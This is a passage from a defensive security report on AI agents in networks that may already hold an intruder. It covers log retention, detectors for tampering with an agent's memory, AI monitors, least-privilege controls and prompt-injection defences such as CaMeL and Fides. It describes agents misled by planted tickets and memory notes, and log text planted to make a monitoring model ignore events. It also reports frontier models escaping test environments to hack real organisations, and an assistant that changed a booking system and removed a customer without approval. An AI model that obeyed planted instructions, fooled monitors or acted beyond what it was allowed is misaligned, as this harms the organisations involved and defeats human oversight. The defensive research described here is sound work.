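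The cases also differ in how long the intruder stayed hidden. Drift is the only case in the table with a documented intrusion of several months before the attacker used the agent's access. The worms spread quickly and stole what they could, although their changes to settings were meant to last. The record includes a long hidden intrusion and manipulated agents, but no confirmed case combines the two.

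### Old weaknesses or a new way to act unseen?

Security specialists interpret this record in two ways. Some think agents mostly inherit weaknesses that other software has had for decades. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributes the great majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Sophos (2026) similarly concludes that AI is speeding up attacks but has not led to new types.

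Both statements are largely about attackers who use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on a victim's agents. Google offers more direct evidence. In February, Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks by advanced state-backed or similar groups on leading models or generative AI products. In May, Google Cloud reported that attackers hadn't made a breakthrough against the models' own defences and were using traditional methods against the software around the models.

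This reading explains how the attackers got in. The Drift intruder used a compromised code account and stored secrets, and the Nx attacker used a flaw in an automated job and a stolen publishing token. Check Point Research also describes many attacks on AI systems that don't require a model to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, one flaw left about 300,000 internet-facing model servers leaking prompts and keys. A company with better control of its tokens and software packages would have avoided much of the harm in the table, even if it knew nothing about language models.

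The other reading is that agents give an intruder a new way to act unseen. Okta calls them "a significant new attack surface", and an intruder's use of an agent can pass for the agent's normal work. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra note that instruction files can cause harm without containing any malicious code, because the agent supplies the actions. Unlike the history of stolen tokens, this reading explains why the Nx malware used prompts and why a note in an assistant's memory was worth planting.

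Google Cloud warns that an intruder with access to a company's AI systems could use its internal models and tools to find and copy sensitive information at scale, or to move deeper into the network. This is almost exactly the Tarnbrook problem, but Google Cloud describes it as a possibility and doesn't cite a case.

The two readings are partly compatible, and Check Point Research lists both as causes of attacks on AI systems. In nearly all of the confirmed intrusions, an old weakness let the attacker in, and in a few the agent then gave the attacker something extra. The readings differ mainly on how much that extra matters. The confirmed cases favour the first reading, since none required an agent for the main theft. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Mandiant's judgement covers 2025 and the worms that altered coding agents appeared in 2026. A case in which an agent gave an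 intruder access that neither stolen tokens nor ordinary malware could have provided would greatly strengthen the second reading.

### Why missing logs could hide cases

A hidden intruder may already have redirected an AI agent without anybody recognising it. An ordinary system log records which account made a change and when. To show that an intruder redirected an agent, investigators would also need to know what the agent had read, what was in its memory and which tools it called. Without those records, the agent's actions look like authorised changes or a software mistake, and investigators might blame a stolen password.

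The Drift investigators were luckier because the logs survived, as Larsen and colleagues report. The intruder had deleted the jobs that ran the queries, but customers could use the logs to check what had been taken. The logs were informative because the intruder had queried Salesforce directly. If someone had misled an agent into running the same queries, a list of them would not have shown why the agent ran them.

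When criminals attack with their own agents, victims may see little of what the AI did. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers could reconstruct the AI's part only because they obtained records from the attacker's servers, which showed 1,088 typed instructions and 5,317 commands that the AI had carried out. Check Point Research says that in most of the AI-run attacks it documented, the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victim's defences, revealed the AI's role. A company is better placed with its own agent because it can record what the agent does, but only if it set up the recording before the incident.

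In a Check Point survey reported by IT Voice, 54% of organisations said they had experienced an AI-related security incident, and another 24% couldn't tell because they lacked visibility. Check Point sells security products, and "AI-related" could cover much milder events than a hijacked agent, so the 54% doesn't measure how often intruders redirect agents. The 24% is more relevant here because those organisations could not have reported a hijacked agent even if they had one.

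None of this shows that hidden cases exist. They might be rare because agents with broad access are fairly new, and an intruder with a stolen token often doesn't need to mislead a model. Security companies also have a strong commercial interest in finding and publishing the first clear example. Still, the lack of a confirmed case would be more reassuring if more companies kept the records needed to confirm one.

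## How can a hidden intruder or a redirected agent be detected?

Defenders find hidden intruders by searching for traces of known attacks and by investigating unusual behaviour. Both methods need logs that go back far enough. A redirected agent is harder to detect, because it uses its own account and tools whether or not it is following an intruder's instructions. When researchers tested nine detectors on changes to an agent's stored state, the ones that caught nearly every attack also raised alarms on more than half of the normal runs.

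### Known traces and unusual behaviour

A known trace, or indicator of compromise, is something attackers left behind in an earlier case, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server they used. Security companies publish these traces, and defenders search for them in their own files and logs. The search can also uncover old intrusions. If Tarnbrook learns in December that a group of spies used a certain server in March, it can search its March logs for connections to that server, provided it still has those logs.

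Searching for known traces doesn't detect an attacker who leaves only unfamiliar ones or none. Attackers now change their servers quickly and write custom programs that run only in a machine's memory, so Kutscher considers known traces insufficient on their own. An intruder who signs in with an employee's real password may also leave no known trace.

Kutscher therefore recommends behavioural detection, in which defenders record normal activity as a baseline and investigate departures from it. Such departures include unauthorised access to network devices, unusually large batches of automated requests, and odd uses of the tokens that connect one online service to another. The Drift theft involved at least two of these, since the intruder used stolen tokens to export customer data in bulk.

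A baseline is less useful if the intruder arrived before the defenders started recording it. Suppose Tarnbrook's intruder has a spare account that connects to the same server every Sunday night. If the company starts its baseline now, those connections will look like routine maintenance. Tarnbrook would do better to compare its accounts with a source the intruder didn't influence, for example by asking each department which accounts it uses.

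Minor alerts also deserve more attention than they usually get. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. According to Kutscher, the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A routine malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a more serious attack.

Many organisations still monitor their networks poorly. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists inadequate monitoring among the problems that the agency's teams keep finding when they test networks and hunt for intruders. CISA recently simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations, with very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). One organisation failed to detect and quarantine the threat (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure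 Red Team Findings*). Two tests can't establish a failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume that an important organisation has good detection.

### Devices without monitoring

Tarnbrook could install excellent detection software on all 300 servers and still miss an intruder on a router or firewall that can't run it. Kutscher describes spies who use a network device's traffic-recording function to collect passwords and other sensitive data in transit, so they may never need to access a server.

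These devices are also hard to examine afterwards. They have little storage, and malware on them often survives a restart and standard clean-up. An investigator may find too little evidence to confirm that an attacker was there, let alone what the attacker did.

Defenders first need to know which devices they own, and NSA calls a network inventory "foundational" for this reason. They can then collect the logs those devices produce. Kutscher recommends sending administrative and application logs from network devices, along with records from virtualisation hosts, to central long-term storage. The copies survive if an intruder later deletes the originals. The intruder might also stop a device from sending logs, so an alert should trigger when a device's logs stop arriving.

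### Why 90 days of logs are too few

Suppose an organisation keeps logs for 90 days. An intruder enters on day 1, and the defenders discover the intrusion on day 400, which is close to the 393-day mean for BRICKSTORM. The logs then cover days 311 to 400:

90 ÷ 400 = 22.5%

The other 310 days, including the break-in, are missing from the logs. Investigators may never learn how the intruder got in, so they can't be sure they have closed that route. This is why Mandiant advises organisations to keep logs well beyond 90 days. The table shows how much of an intrusion each retention period would cover if the logs are complete.

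| Logs kept for | 122-day intrusion | 400-day intrusion | Five-year intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 74% | 22.5% | 5% |
| Six months | All | 46% | 10% |
| One year | All | 91% | 20% |
| 30 months | All | All | 50% |

An agent makes the gap more harmful. Tarnbrook's intruder had been in the network for about 240 days when the agent started work. If the company finds the intruder on day 400, the agent will have run for 160 days, but logs kept for 90 days will no longer cover the first 70. The agent's memory was nearly empty in those weeks, which is when a false note seems to have the most influence.

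The US government has shortened the period for which federal agencies must keep logs. The earlier rule required 30 months, 12 of them in active storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. Vought's memorandum of 22 May, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), sets the new rule. Agencies must now be able to search at least six months of logs and retrieve at least one year, FedScoop reports.

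The reason is partly cost. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) quotes the memorandum's criticism of earlier rules for the "retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". FedScoop adds that stored logs are little help in a fast-moving investigation if analysts can't search them quickly.

This is a fair criticism, and one year is still four times the common 90 days. But one year of records would not cover the first month of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, or the first four years of a five-year one. Companies could probably avoid most of the cost by keeping only the most useful records for several years, such as sign-ins, new accounts, changes to permissions and administrative logs from network devices. These take up far less space than a full record of network traffic.

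CISA's logging guidelines, released in August, allow for this kind of selection. They separate data that analysts must be able to search immediately, data that can move to cheaper storage, and data that nobody should be able to alter (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

CISA also warns that a log an organisation has kept can still be useless if it arrives too late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps, or survives only as a summary. Central storage can make searching easier, but CISA considers a fragile central store worse than a well-coordinated set of separate ones. In a compromised network, an intruder who controls the central store can also stop defenders from seeing what is happening and corrupt the evidence at the same time.

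### What to record about an agent

To judge whether somebody redirected its agent, Tarnbrook would need at least five pieces of information about each change the agent made.

| Record | What it establishes | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | The maintenance agent, acting under its own identity |
| Source of the request | What started the task, and what else the agent read | A ticket from a warehouse employee's account |
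| Tool call | What the agent tried to do | Change a setting on the payroll server |
| Result | What actually happened | The server accepted the change |
| Change to stored state | What the agent will carry into later tasks | A new note about the payroll server |

Each entry in the example looks normal by itself, but together they show that a ticket from the warehouse led to a change in payroll, which somebody should investigate.

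The joint guidance on agents that CISA (2026) and its foreign partners released on 1 May goes further, asking operators to monitor everything an agent does, as well as its inputs and outputs. According to TechInformed, this includes prompts, tool calls, uses of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The agencies also want operators to log changes to identities and privileges, and to use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs. For example, if Tarnbrook's agent reports that it restarted a server, the server should have a record of the restart.

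These comparisons are worthless if the agent can edit both records. A redirected agent could use its administrator rights to alter logs on any of Tarnbrook's servers. The monitor therefore needs its own machine and account, and the agent should be able to send records to it but never change or delete them. A redirected agent could also leave out suspicious actions if it writes the only record of its work.

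An intruder may be able to reach the monitor even if the agent can't. If administrators sign in to the monitor through the company's ordinary directory, an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can sign in too. Tarnbrook could give the monitor separate accounts and let very few people use them. This adds work for the administrators, but it seems worthwhile in a network that may already be compromised.

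### What NIST, NSA and CISA recommend

The October guidance for AI developers from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices, which the agencies note may also suit organisations that deploy advanced agents. Two of the ten concern detection: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors themselves.

Much of the preparation that the agencies recommend also makes detection easier:

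- Operators should write down the limits of an agent's task, which gives a monitor something to compare the agent's actions with.
- They should map the places where an agent could leave something that lasts, and the channels it could use to communicate without permission.
- Any network access the agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway.
- Operators should decide in advance which signs indicate an incident or a near miss, and how serious each would be.
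- They should let outsiders report problems, and test their controls before relying on them.

The NSA (2026) announcement describes three kinds of harmful activity: contact with systems or tools that the agent may not use, movement of sensitive data to places where it doesn't belong, and the use of software flaws to gain access. A monitor at Tarnbrook could check for all three regardless of why the agent acted, so it can also catch a redirected agent, even though the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes that case.

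Federal agencies wrote their guidance on frontier AI systems after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. If the developers of the most advanced agents can't tell how often this happened, an ordinary company should not assume that it would notice such an escape.

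### Can the operating system tell a malicious change from a normal one?

The operating system carries out every change to a file, so it is an obvious place to look for tampering with an agent's stored state. Chen and colleagues tested how well this works. They assumed that an attacker had already redirected the agent through something it read, but that the attacker did not control the machine or its defences.

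Harmful changes to an agent's stored state are hard to detect because the agent has to change that state to do its job. Tarnbrook's maintenance agent might add the line "Server 114 needs a restart after every update" to its notes after learning this during a repair. An intruder's ticket could also mislead the agent into adding another line of the same length, from the same account, to the same file.

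Chen and colleagues state this condition formally. Let a be a change that an attacker caused, ℓ a legitimate change to the same file, and π(x) the information about a change x that a detector receives. The two changes are indistinguishable to that detector when

π(a) = π(ℓ)

A detector that bases its decision only on π must then treat both changes alike. It can block both and stop the agent from learning, or allow both and let the attack through. Tuning the detector can't help, because its input lacks the information needed to tell the two changes apart.

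Whether the condition holds depends on what the detector receives. If it also reads the text, or knows which ticket the agent was working on, π contains more information and the two changes may no longer match. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack overlaps with a legitimate change, or that an operating system could never use richer information.

The researchers classified attacks by target (memory, instructions or configuration), by method (modifying, adding, deleting or making something unreadable) and by the size of the change, which gave 23 valid types. The test agent was a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux that did coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance. The researchers used 176 normal runs to train the detectors that needed training, and another 60 to measure false alarms.

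They also collected 55 malicious runs. In 35, planted content led the model to make a harmful change that persisted. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly through the agent's account. They recorded activity through five sources: two Linux services that report file events, the system's audit log, a monitor inside the kernel, and a full capture of system calls (programs' requests to the operating system). None of the normal runs lost any recorded events, and the sources recorded all 16 operations in a separate test, so poor visibility doesn't explain the results.

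The researchers tested five file protections against six attacks that tried to change the agent's main memory file. Two protections let some of the attacks through. The other three blocked all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

**Detection.** The table shows how nine detectors performed. Some could judge only part of the 55 attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of those it could judge | False alarms on normal runs |
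|---|---|---|
| Comparison of files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Fixed rules about system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Graph of which programs touched which files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, one baseline for all work | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Size and timing, a baseline for each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
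| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Single decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| Sum of small decision trees | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Only one detector caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly every normal run, so its alarms barely help distinguish attacks from normal runs. The file comparison reliably detects changes but can't tell which ones are malicious. The agent changed its stored state in 32 of the 60 normal runs, and the file comparison flagged exactly those 32.

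The single decision tree had one of the lowest false-alarm rates, at 5%, but it could judge only 23 of the 55 attacks. It caught 15 of those, or 27% of all attacks. Giving each kind of work its own baseline cut false alarms from ten to seven and increased the number of attacks caught by one.

The researchers also checked whether they could use the records to trace what made a change. They identified the changed file and the responsible program in all 21 malicious runs and all 21 matching normal ones. Where a file had carried the relevant content to the agent, they could link that file to the change in 12 of 13 malicious runs and all 13 normal ones. This would be very useful to an investigator who already suspects a particular change, but it doesn't help identify which changes to suspect.

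Backups that the agent couldn't reach restored the original state in all eight additional attacks tested. When the agent's own account could reach the backups, an attack that also destroyed them made recovery impossible. Somebody still has to choose a clean recovery point, and restoring it also discards legitimate changes made since then. A typical session changed one stored item, and the average per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across the four kinds of work.

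These numbers come from one simplified agent on one operating system, and the 60 normal runs cover only 20 different tasks. The exact rates would surely differ at Tarnbrook, but the difficulty would probably remain, because any agent that updates its own memory needs permission to do so. Chen and colleagues suggest making such updates a separate step, for example by sending them through a trusted program that is given the agent's current task, but they haven't tested whether this would be enough.

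### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector better than any in the study would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent makes 10,000 changes to its stored state in a year, 5 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones would raise about 500 false alarms and 4 or 5 correct ones.

- Real alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
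- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.05 = about 500
- All alarms: about 504
- Share that are real: 4.5 ÷ 504 = about 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, although the detector is right about 95% of the time. For half of the alarms to be real, Tarnbrook would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.045%, or one in every 2,200 legitimate changes. No detector in the study had a rate anywhere near that low, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the study measured false alarms per run and this example counts them per change.

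Reviewing 504 alarms a year at ten minutes each would take 84 hours, which might be tolerable. The bigger danger is that a reviewer who sees about 110 false alarms for every real one stops looking carefully. The reviewer also needs more information than the detector had, or a malicious change will look normal to them too.

A second detector could help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and Tarnbrook investigates only the changes that both detectors flag, about 4 real alarms and 25 false ones would remain, so roughly one in seven would be real. But two detectors that receive the same information will often make the same mistakes. If π(a) = π(ℓ) for both, the second adds nothing in that case. The joint guidance calls for independent monitors, and this calculation suggests that they should differ in the evidence they use as well as in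 who built them.

### Monitors that read content and intent

A monitor that reads the text of a change, the ticket behind it and the agent's reasoning has a better chance of spotting an attack. If a ticket about a printer leads the agent to save a note granting someone administrator rights, a reader can see that something is wrong even though the file operation looks normal. Some designs use another language model to judge the agent's actions, and others check them against written policies. Chen and colleagues regard such monitors as a complement to operating-system defences. They cite research on attackers who adapt to the monitors as evidence that the problem is still open.

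Reading a note doesn't always reveal whether an intruder planted it. "Server 114 needs a restart after every update" might be true, or an intruder might have written it to cause regular interruptions. To tell the difference, the monitor would need information about where the claim came from, or someone would have to check the server.

An intruder's text can mislead a language model that monitors the agent, just as it can mislead the agent. The monitor is therefore not a fully independent check, especially if it reads the same ticket as the agent. It may help to give the monitor no tools and to show it a record of the agent's actions before the text that prompted them.

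Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the October guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone, although the quoted passage is about testing controls. Security and AI experts told CyberScoop that a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best.

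AI monitors are widely used, but there is limited evidence on how well they work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood". The institute also warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor deployed AI systems, drawing on three workshops and a literature survey, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods. A company can reasonably use an AI monitor to decide which actions a person should examine first, but it would be rash to treat the monitor's approval as proof that an action is safe.

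### Using AI to search for old intrusions

AI could also help defenders look for an intruder who got in before the agent was deployed. Tarnbrook's staff couldn't read a year of logs from 300 servers, but a model might connect an odd sign-in in February with a new account in June. It can't find evidence that the company has already deleted, though, and it will still turn up many harmless oddities for each real trace of an intruder.

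CISA's logging guidelines cover the use of AI to detect, prioritise and investigate suspicious activity. They treat the AI's output as derived data, separate from the original record of an event. Zorz reports that CISA wants agencies to preserve the link between the two and to keep enough detail for someone else to reproduce or challenge the result. People should review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. For example, if an AI reports that a Tarnbrook administrator's account belongs to an intruder, an analyst should check the original sign-in records before anyone disables the account.

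An intruder could plant text in the logs with instructions for the model to ignore certain events. Tarnbrook could reduce this risk by giving the model copies of the logs and no ability to change anything, and having an analyst examine a sample of the records the model dismissed.

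## How can an agent's access be limited so that an intruder gains less?

An organisation can limit what an intruder gains by giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, letting them expire when the task ends, and checking the agent's actions with software outside the model. Government guidance recommends most of this. Researchers have also designed systems that stop untrusted text from steering an agent. One of these systems blocked every attack in a standard test, but they often reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. They also rely on some component that the intruder doesn't control.

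### The joint government guidance

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives 1 May 2026 as the date of first publication, while NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, a discrepancy probably explained by the time difference between Canberra and Washington. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition with slightly different wording, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July.

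The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with invented examples.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker compromises a minor tool of a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent keeps relying on old permission decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
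| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or somebody manipulates it | An agent with orders to keep a system running switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's invented results, and one of them then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered records don't show which one made the mistake |

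The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case, from August, of the behaviour risk. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user hadn't approved either action, and no attacker was involved.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They add that dropping a low-value process may be safer than handing it to an agent. Tarnbrook's maintenance agent has administrator rights on 300 servers, including payroll, which goes against the advice on both access and tasks. An agent that read tickets and suggested repairs to a technician would follow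 the advice much more closely.

### What each measure stops

The table shows seven ways to limit an agent's access. Most of them are much older than AI agents.

| Measure | At Tarnbrook | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A payroll ticket gives the agent rights on the payroll server only | A bad ticket about one server leading to changes on the other 299 |
| Separate agent identities | Each agent signs in with its own key, never with an employee's account | One stolen key opening several agents' access, and records that confuse agents with people |
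| Short-lived tokens | A token expires after an hour, or when the repair ends | The use of a token that an intruder finds in an old file or log |
| Network allowlist | The agent's machine can contact only the addresses on a list | The agent sending data to an unlisted address that an intruder has chosen |
| Single-use environment | Each repair runs on a fresh virtual machine, which the company then deletes | Altered files on that machine surviving into the next repair |
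| Isolated management systems | Administrators set the agent's limits from separate machines and accounts | An intruder with an ordinary stolen password removing the limits |
| Human approval | A person confirms each payroll change before the agent makes it | A harmful change that the person recognises as harmful |

Least privilege works best if the company checks permissions at every action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if a system checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer applies. It also says that agents should never be able to change their own permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that permission for one step doesn't imply permission for the next. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a document isn't automatically allowed to send it to someone.

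A single-use environment inherits any compromise in the template it is built from, and replacing it doesn't clean the agent's memory if the company stores that elsewhere. Isolated management systems protect the other six measures, because anyone who can edit the agent's limits can undo them. For a company that may already have an intruder, isolating these systems is probably the first measure to put in place.

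Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when the agent needs human approval. The guidance suggests requiring approval for resetting systems, opening outbound network connections and deleting critical records, and says any request to delete logs should wait until a person approves it. But people who approve too many requests stop reading them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this "confirmation fatigue".

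Each approval should also cover only one exact action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks what the user approved and carries out only that operation. Under SUDP, an administrator's approval to restart server 114 could not be used to change payroll.

### A token for one hour or for 90 days

Suppose Tarnbrook replaces its 90-day (2,160-hour) access tokens with one-hour tokens. This cuts the maximum useful life of a stolen token by a factor of 2,160, but how much that helps depends on where the intruder is.

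| Situation | 1-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left if the intruder copies the token at a random moment in its life | 30 minutes | 45 days |
| Time left if the intruder finds the token in a log one day after its issue | None | 89 days |
| Access over 90 days if the intruder stays on the machine that receives new tokens | 2,160 hours | 2,160 hours |
| Longest remaining access after the intruder loses that machine | 1 hour | 90 days |

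In the third situation, the tokens' short lifetime makes almost no difference. The machine receives 2,160 one-hour tokens over the 90 days, and the intruder can copy each one as it arrives. A persistent intruder is quite likely to be in this position.

Short-lived tokens force an intruder to stay on the machine and keep copying new ones, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Once the company removes the intruder, any stolen tokens soon expire. In the Salesloft Drift theft, the intruder used stolen tokens for at least ten days. One-hour tokens would have prevented that unless the intruder could keep collecting new ones.

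A company can also keep credentials off the agent's machine. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and acts on the agent's requests. An intruder on the agent's machine could still send requests, but could not steal a reusable token to use elsewhere, and the intermediary could refuse requests outside the current task.

### Agents that nobody uses any more

Companies often leave an agent's access in place after they stop using the agent. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports October findings from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The dormant agents kept their credentials and connections.

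Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure includes agents that their owners still need. A quarterly agent would normally run within 180 days, so the 180-day figure of 44% is the better estimate of abandoned agents. Arrakis sells security for agents and studied only its own customers, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

Someone outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because these agents accepted requests without checking who sent them. Of all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their configuration, and 70% were connected to at least one sensitive service. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes an unused agent's access "because in most companies nobody owns it". An intruder who finds an unused agent gets working access that no employee is watching.

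The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a trusted register of agents and their keys, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to anything not on it. Tarnbrook could also give every agent a named owner and an end date, so that its access lapses unless the owner renews it.

### Learning the limits from normal work

Writing precise limits by hand takes a lot of time, especially for an agent with many tools. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, derive the limits from records of an agent's normal work:

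1. During a trial period, the system records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs.
2. It builds a graph of the tool calls that may follow one another.
3. It groups similar inputs and turns each group into a general pattern. In one example, the agent could read only text files, and only between 07:33 and 20:25.
4. From then on, it checks every call against both the graph and the patterns. If a call doesn't fit, it raises an alarm and can stop the agent.

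The system allows a call only if the order is in the graph and the input fits at least one learned pattern.

The researchers tested this on a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. For each agent, they used 60 normal tasks to learn a policy, then tested it on another 40 normal tasks and ten misleading ones. Across both agents, AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 misleading tasks and wrongly blocked eight (10%) of the 80 normal ones. Another six normal tasks failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools.

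Both misses involved the IT support agent, the one most like Tarnbrook's. Twenty attacks are too few for a reliable rate, and some were crude, such as a malformed email address that an ordinary web form would reject. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. A newer one would probably invent fewer file names, but that might not change how well the learned patterns separate good inputs from bad ones.

The trial period is a bigger problem for Tarnbrook. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during it, though they suggest dropping rare inputs or having IT staff review them. If an intruder is already in the network, the policy could permit whatever the intruder was doing during the trial, as could any baseline that starts after a break-in. The company could learn the policy on an isolated copy of its systems, using tickets that trusted staff wrote for the purpose. However, the policy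 would then cover less of the variety in real tickets and block more legitimate work.

### Limits in the operating system

An ordinary operating system offers programs general abilities, such as opening files and making network connections, and then checks permissions. AgenticOS, designed by Zhao and colleagues, withholds these abilities from the agent altogether.

Before the agent starts, someone submits a manifest, a list of what the task requires. For a payroll repair at Tarnbrook, the manifest might list one server, two configuration files and a set of tests. The system then builds an environment that contains only what the manifest lists. If network access isn't listed, the environment has no function for making a network connection, so even an attacker with full control of the agent has no such function to call.

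The agent sends a structured request for each action, such as "run the tests". One component compares the request with the manifest, the spending limits and the rules on where data may go. If the request is approved, a separate gateway carries it out. The gateway holds all passwords and tokens. The agent gets only permissions to request specific operations, and it can't copy these permissions for use elsewhere.

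Zhao and colleagues present a concept and report no measurements of its protection or speed. They expect each request to take longer than in an ordinary system because it passes through several components. Existing software would also need changes to run in the agent's environment. They acknowledge that an agent could still combine permitted operations harmfully, for example by summarising a sensitive document and sending the summary out. The design therefore also tracks data flows and asks a person to approve risky ones.

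The manifests and approvals come from the management systems, so the design depends on keeping the intruder out of those.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text decide what the agent does. They build on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, one model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and only returns values, such as a date or a name.

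CaMeL's planning model writes a program from the user's request. Suppose an administrator asks Tarnbrook's agent to restart the server named in a ticket. The program would fetch the ticket, use the second model to extract the server's name, and restart that server. A hidden instruction in the ticket can't add a step to the program, but it might still change the name that the second model returns. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against rules for each tool, as *SPA* (2026) describes. A rule could require an administrator to confirm any server name that came from a ticket.

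Fides, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels every piece of data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. When the model reads several pieces, the whole context gets the most restrictive combination of their labels:

label(context) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pieces the model has read, and ⊔ combines two labels by keeping the stricter one. A single untrusted ticket therefore makes the whole context untrusted. A fixed rule can then block consequential actions, such as sending email outside the company, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

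If the system did only this, an agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it read its first ticket. Fides therefore stores untrusted text in a named variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools can supply it in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

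The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack. With the rules in force, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1 (both models are now old), because hiding untrusted text allowed it to do more. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

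*AutoDojo* (2026) includes newer models in its June tests of CaMeL and a related design, DRIFT. Across nine combinations of design and model, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, while the agents completed between 26% and 67% of tasks when nobody attacked them. These designs can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Without a defence, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks, and the more successful of two types of attack worked 50.4% of the time. With one of these designs, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 28.1% of tasks.

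*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), however, calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it has to write whole programs where an ordinary agent just picks a tool.

These results apply to Tarnbrook only if the labels are right. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the descriptions of its tools. In one of their examples, they also trust search results from a company database, which is risky if an intruder can edit the database. Tarnbrook could label all its tickets, logs and internal documents as untrusted, but the rules would then restrict much more of the agent's work.

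### The provenance gate

The provenance gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* relies on a record of the sources of everything the agent reads, remembers or writes.

The central rule is that a result inherits the sources of all its inputs. If the agent produces f(b₁, …, bₙ) from the inputs b₁ to bₙ, then

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

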